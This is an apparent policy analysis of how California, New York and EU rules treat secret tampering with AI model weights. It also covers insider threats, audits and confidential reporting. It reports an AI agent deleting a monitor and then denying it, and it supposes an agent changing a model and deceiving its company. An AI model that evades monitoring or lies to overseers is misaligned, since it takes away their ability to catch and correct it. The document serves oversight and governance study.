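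| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights, and training data against sabotage |
| From whom | Internal and external parties | Internal and external parties | Outsiders, staff, contractors and the models themselves |
| Evidence the company must keep or provide | Published framework, quarterly risk summaries, full text of redacted documents for five years | The same | Descriptions of all security measures and of how the company uses the model |
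| Who sees it | The public sees the framework; the Office of Emergency Services sees the summaries | The public sees the framework; DIGIT sees the summaries | Mainly the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Neither state law requires a company to keep an audit log of who changed its model's weights, so a company could meet every publication duty and still be unable to tell a regulator who had altered its model.

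### An altered model that hurts no one

Suppose an employee of a large developer secretly retrains a deployed chatbot to write slightly insecure code for one customer. The company finds the change after a week, restores the approved weights and establishes that nobody was harmed.

California requires no report. The weights were altered without permission, but no one died or was injured, and the deception came from an employee. The result will be the same in New York from January, because New York uses the same definition. New York's original bill might have required a report. An earlier analysis in the National Law Review describes a list of incidents that included the failure of controls on modifying a model. Lawmakers later replaced that list with California's.

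It is less clear whether EU rules require a company to report the secret replacement of a model's weights. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its harm, for example to health, property or critical infrastructure. But the EU's code of practice also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the theft of its weights. Secretly replacing the weights defeats the same controls as stealing them. The company could argue that nobody broke in, nothing left its servers and the model did not cause the breach. A cautious signatory would report it anyway, since the AI Office can ask for the records.

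Small changes to the facts produce different answers:

| What happens | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model hurts no one | No report | No report | Perhaps, within 5 days |
| The altered model's advice injures a user | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report if the injury is serious |
| The altered code costs the customer $50 million | No report | No report | Probably, as serious harm to property |
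| An AI agent, not an employee, makes the change and deceives the company about it | Report if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same | Perhaps, within 5 days |

OpenAI's October cases resemble the last row because one agent deleted a monitor and then denied it. OpenAI disclosed them under its own voluntary process. Whether SB 53 also required a report depends on how much the agents' behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the public cannot see whether OpenAI filed one.

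The company may have broken the law even if it owes no report. If its framework promises that two people approve every change to a deployed model's weights, and one employee made this change alone, California or New York could seek a penalty. The state would first have to learn of the violation, most likely from a whistleblower.

### What technical standards add

Both states require a company's framework to explain how the company uses national and international standards, but do not specify which ones. The most relevant in the US is a secure-development profile for AI that the standards institute NIST published in 2024. It recommends that developers protect weights and training data from unauthorised modification, check the data's integrity before using it, and provide hashes or signatures so that others can verify a model.

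*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, recommends that for models in service, access to weights be limited by role and the weights be kept on secure servers instead of staff devices, encrypted in storage and in transit, and monitored by version. The threats it lists for its access controls are mostly forms of theft. Encryption would not stop the employee in the example, who already had legitimate access. Version monitoring could reveal the change if someone else kept the list of approved versions. SLSA adds rules on who must approve a change to the source code.

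NIST and RAND cannot enforce their advice, but a company that writes it into its framework has to follow it. This gives companies an incentive to be vague, because precise promises carry more legal risk unless regulators insist on precision. A promise to maintain "appropriate safeguards against insiders" is almost impossible to break, but if a company promises two approvals for every change, an investigator could quickly check the logs for them. New York has slightly more room to insist on precision because its act requires large developers to describe their practices "in detail".

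### Telling regulators about insiders

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose one format for reports on internal AI use that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It would have companies argue that their internal use is acceptably safe, with separate arguments about rogue models and rogue insiders. For each, the company would give evidence on three points:

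- **Means:** how much an internal model would help an insider cause harm, compared with public models.
- **Motive:** how the company vets staff, how many people it has flagged as a concern, and any breaches of security rules.
- **Opportunity:** how many people can query, retrain or directly access the weights of its most dangerous models, which actions need more than one person's approval, and what happened when testers played the part of insiders.

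Parts of the proposal go beyond anything companies now publish, including Anthropic's Risk Reports. Companies would report every quarter, and within 14 days if events undermined their argument. Delaney and colleagues say that a significant, unforeseen security incident should prompt a new argument. Secret retraining by an employee, which neither state law covers, would probably qualify because it would show that the controls on weights had failed.

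A regulator would still be reading the company's own account. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to check such accounts by examining whole companies, including their security and decision-making. Auditors would inspect training processes and internal records, and interview staff. From interviews or access logs, they might learn who had the chance to make a hidden change that tests of the finished model missed.

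Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. The first level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives the auditor deeper access and relies less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Until they are feasible, an audit protects better against a rogue engineer than against executives who agree to hide a change.

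Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them through disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise the auditors. They also want an audit's findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which would suit systems that companies update every week.

### Secret or public evidence

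Delaney and colleagues would put the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators. A malicious employee or AI agent could learn what to avoid from a published description of how a company monitors access, which is also why companies rarely publish the results of security tests. Staff whom the company has flagged but not found guilty of anything also deserve privacy. A company may be more candid about a failure if its admission will not appear in the news. California and New York already exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their public-records laws.

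However, when reports are kept secret, customers cannot compare companies and outside researchers cannot point out weak controls. The public has to trust that the regulator has enough expert staff to understand what it receives, and Delaney and colleagues accept that the value of reporting depends on this. ARI cites the tobacco industry as a warning that companies can distort what the public knows despite the available evidence.

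Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. This division is sensible for most findings, but evidence about an executive should go to the board and the regulator first.

From 2027, California will publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents, and New York will do the same from 2028. These reports will cover only what companies and the public submit as critical safety incidents, so tampering that causes no harm may never appear in them. Companies could tell the public more by publishing how many of the changes planted as tests their staff found. They could keep the list of changes staff missed, and the reasons, for the confidential annex.

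Regulators also need to confidentially share what they learn, since a company may report to one state and not another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators. The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies, and the reports stay exempt from public disclosure.
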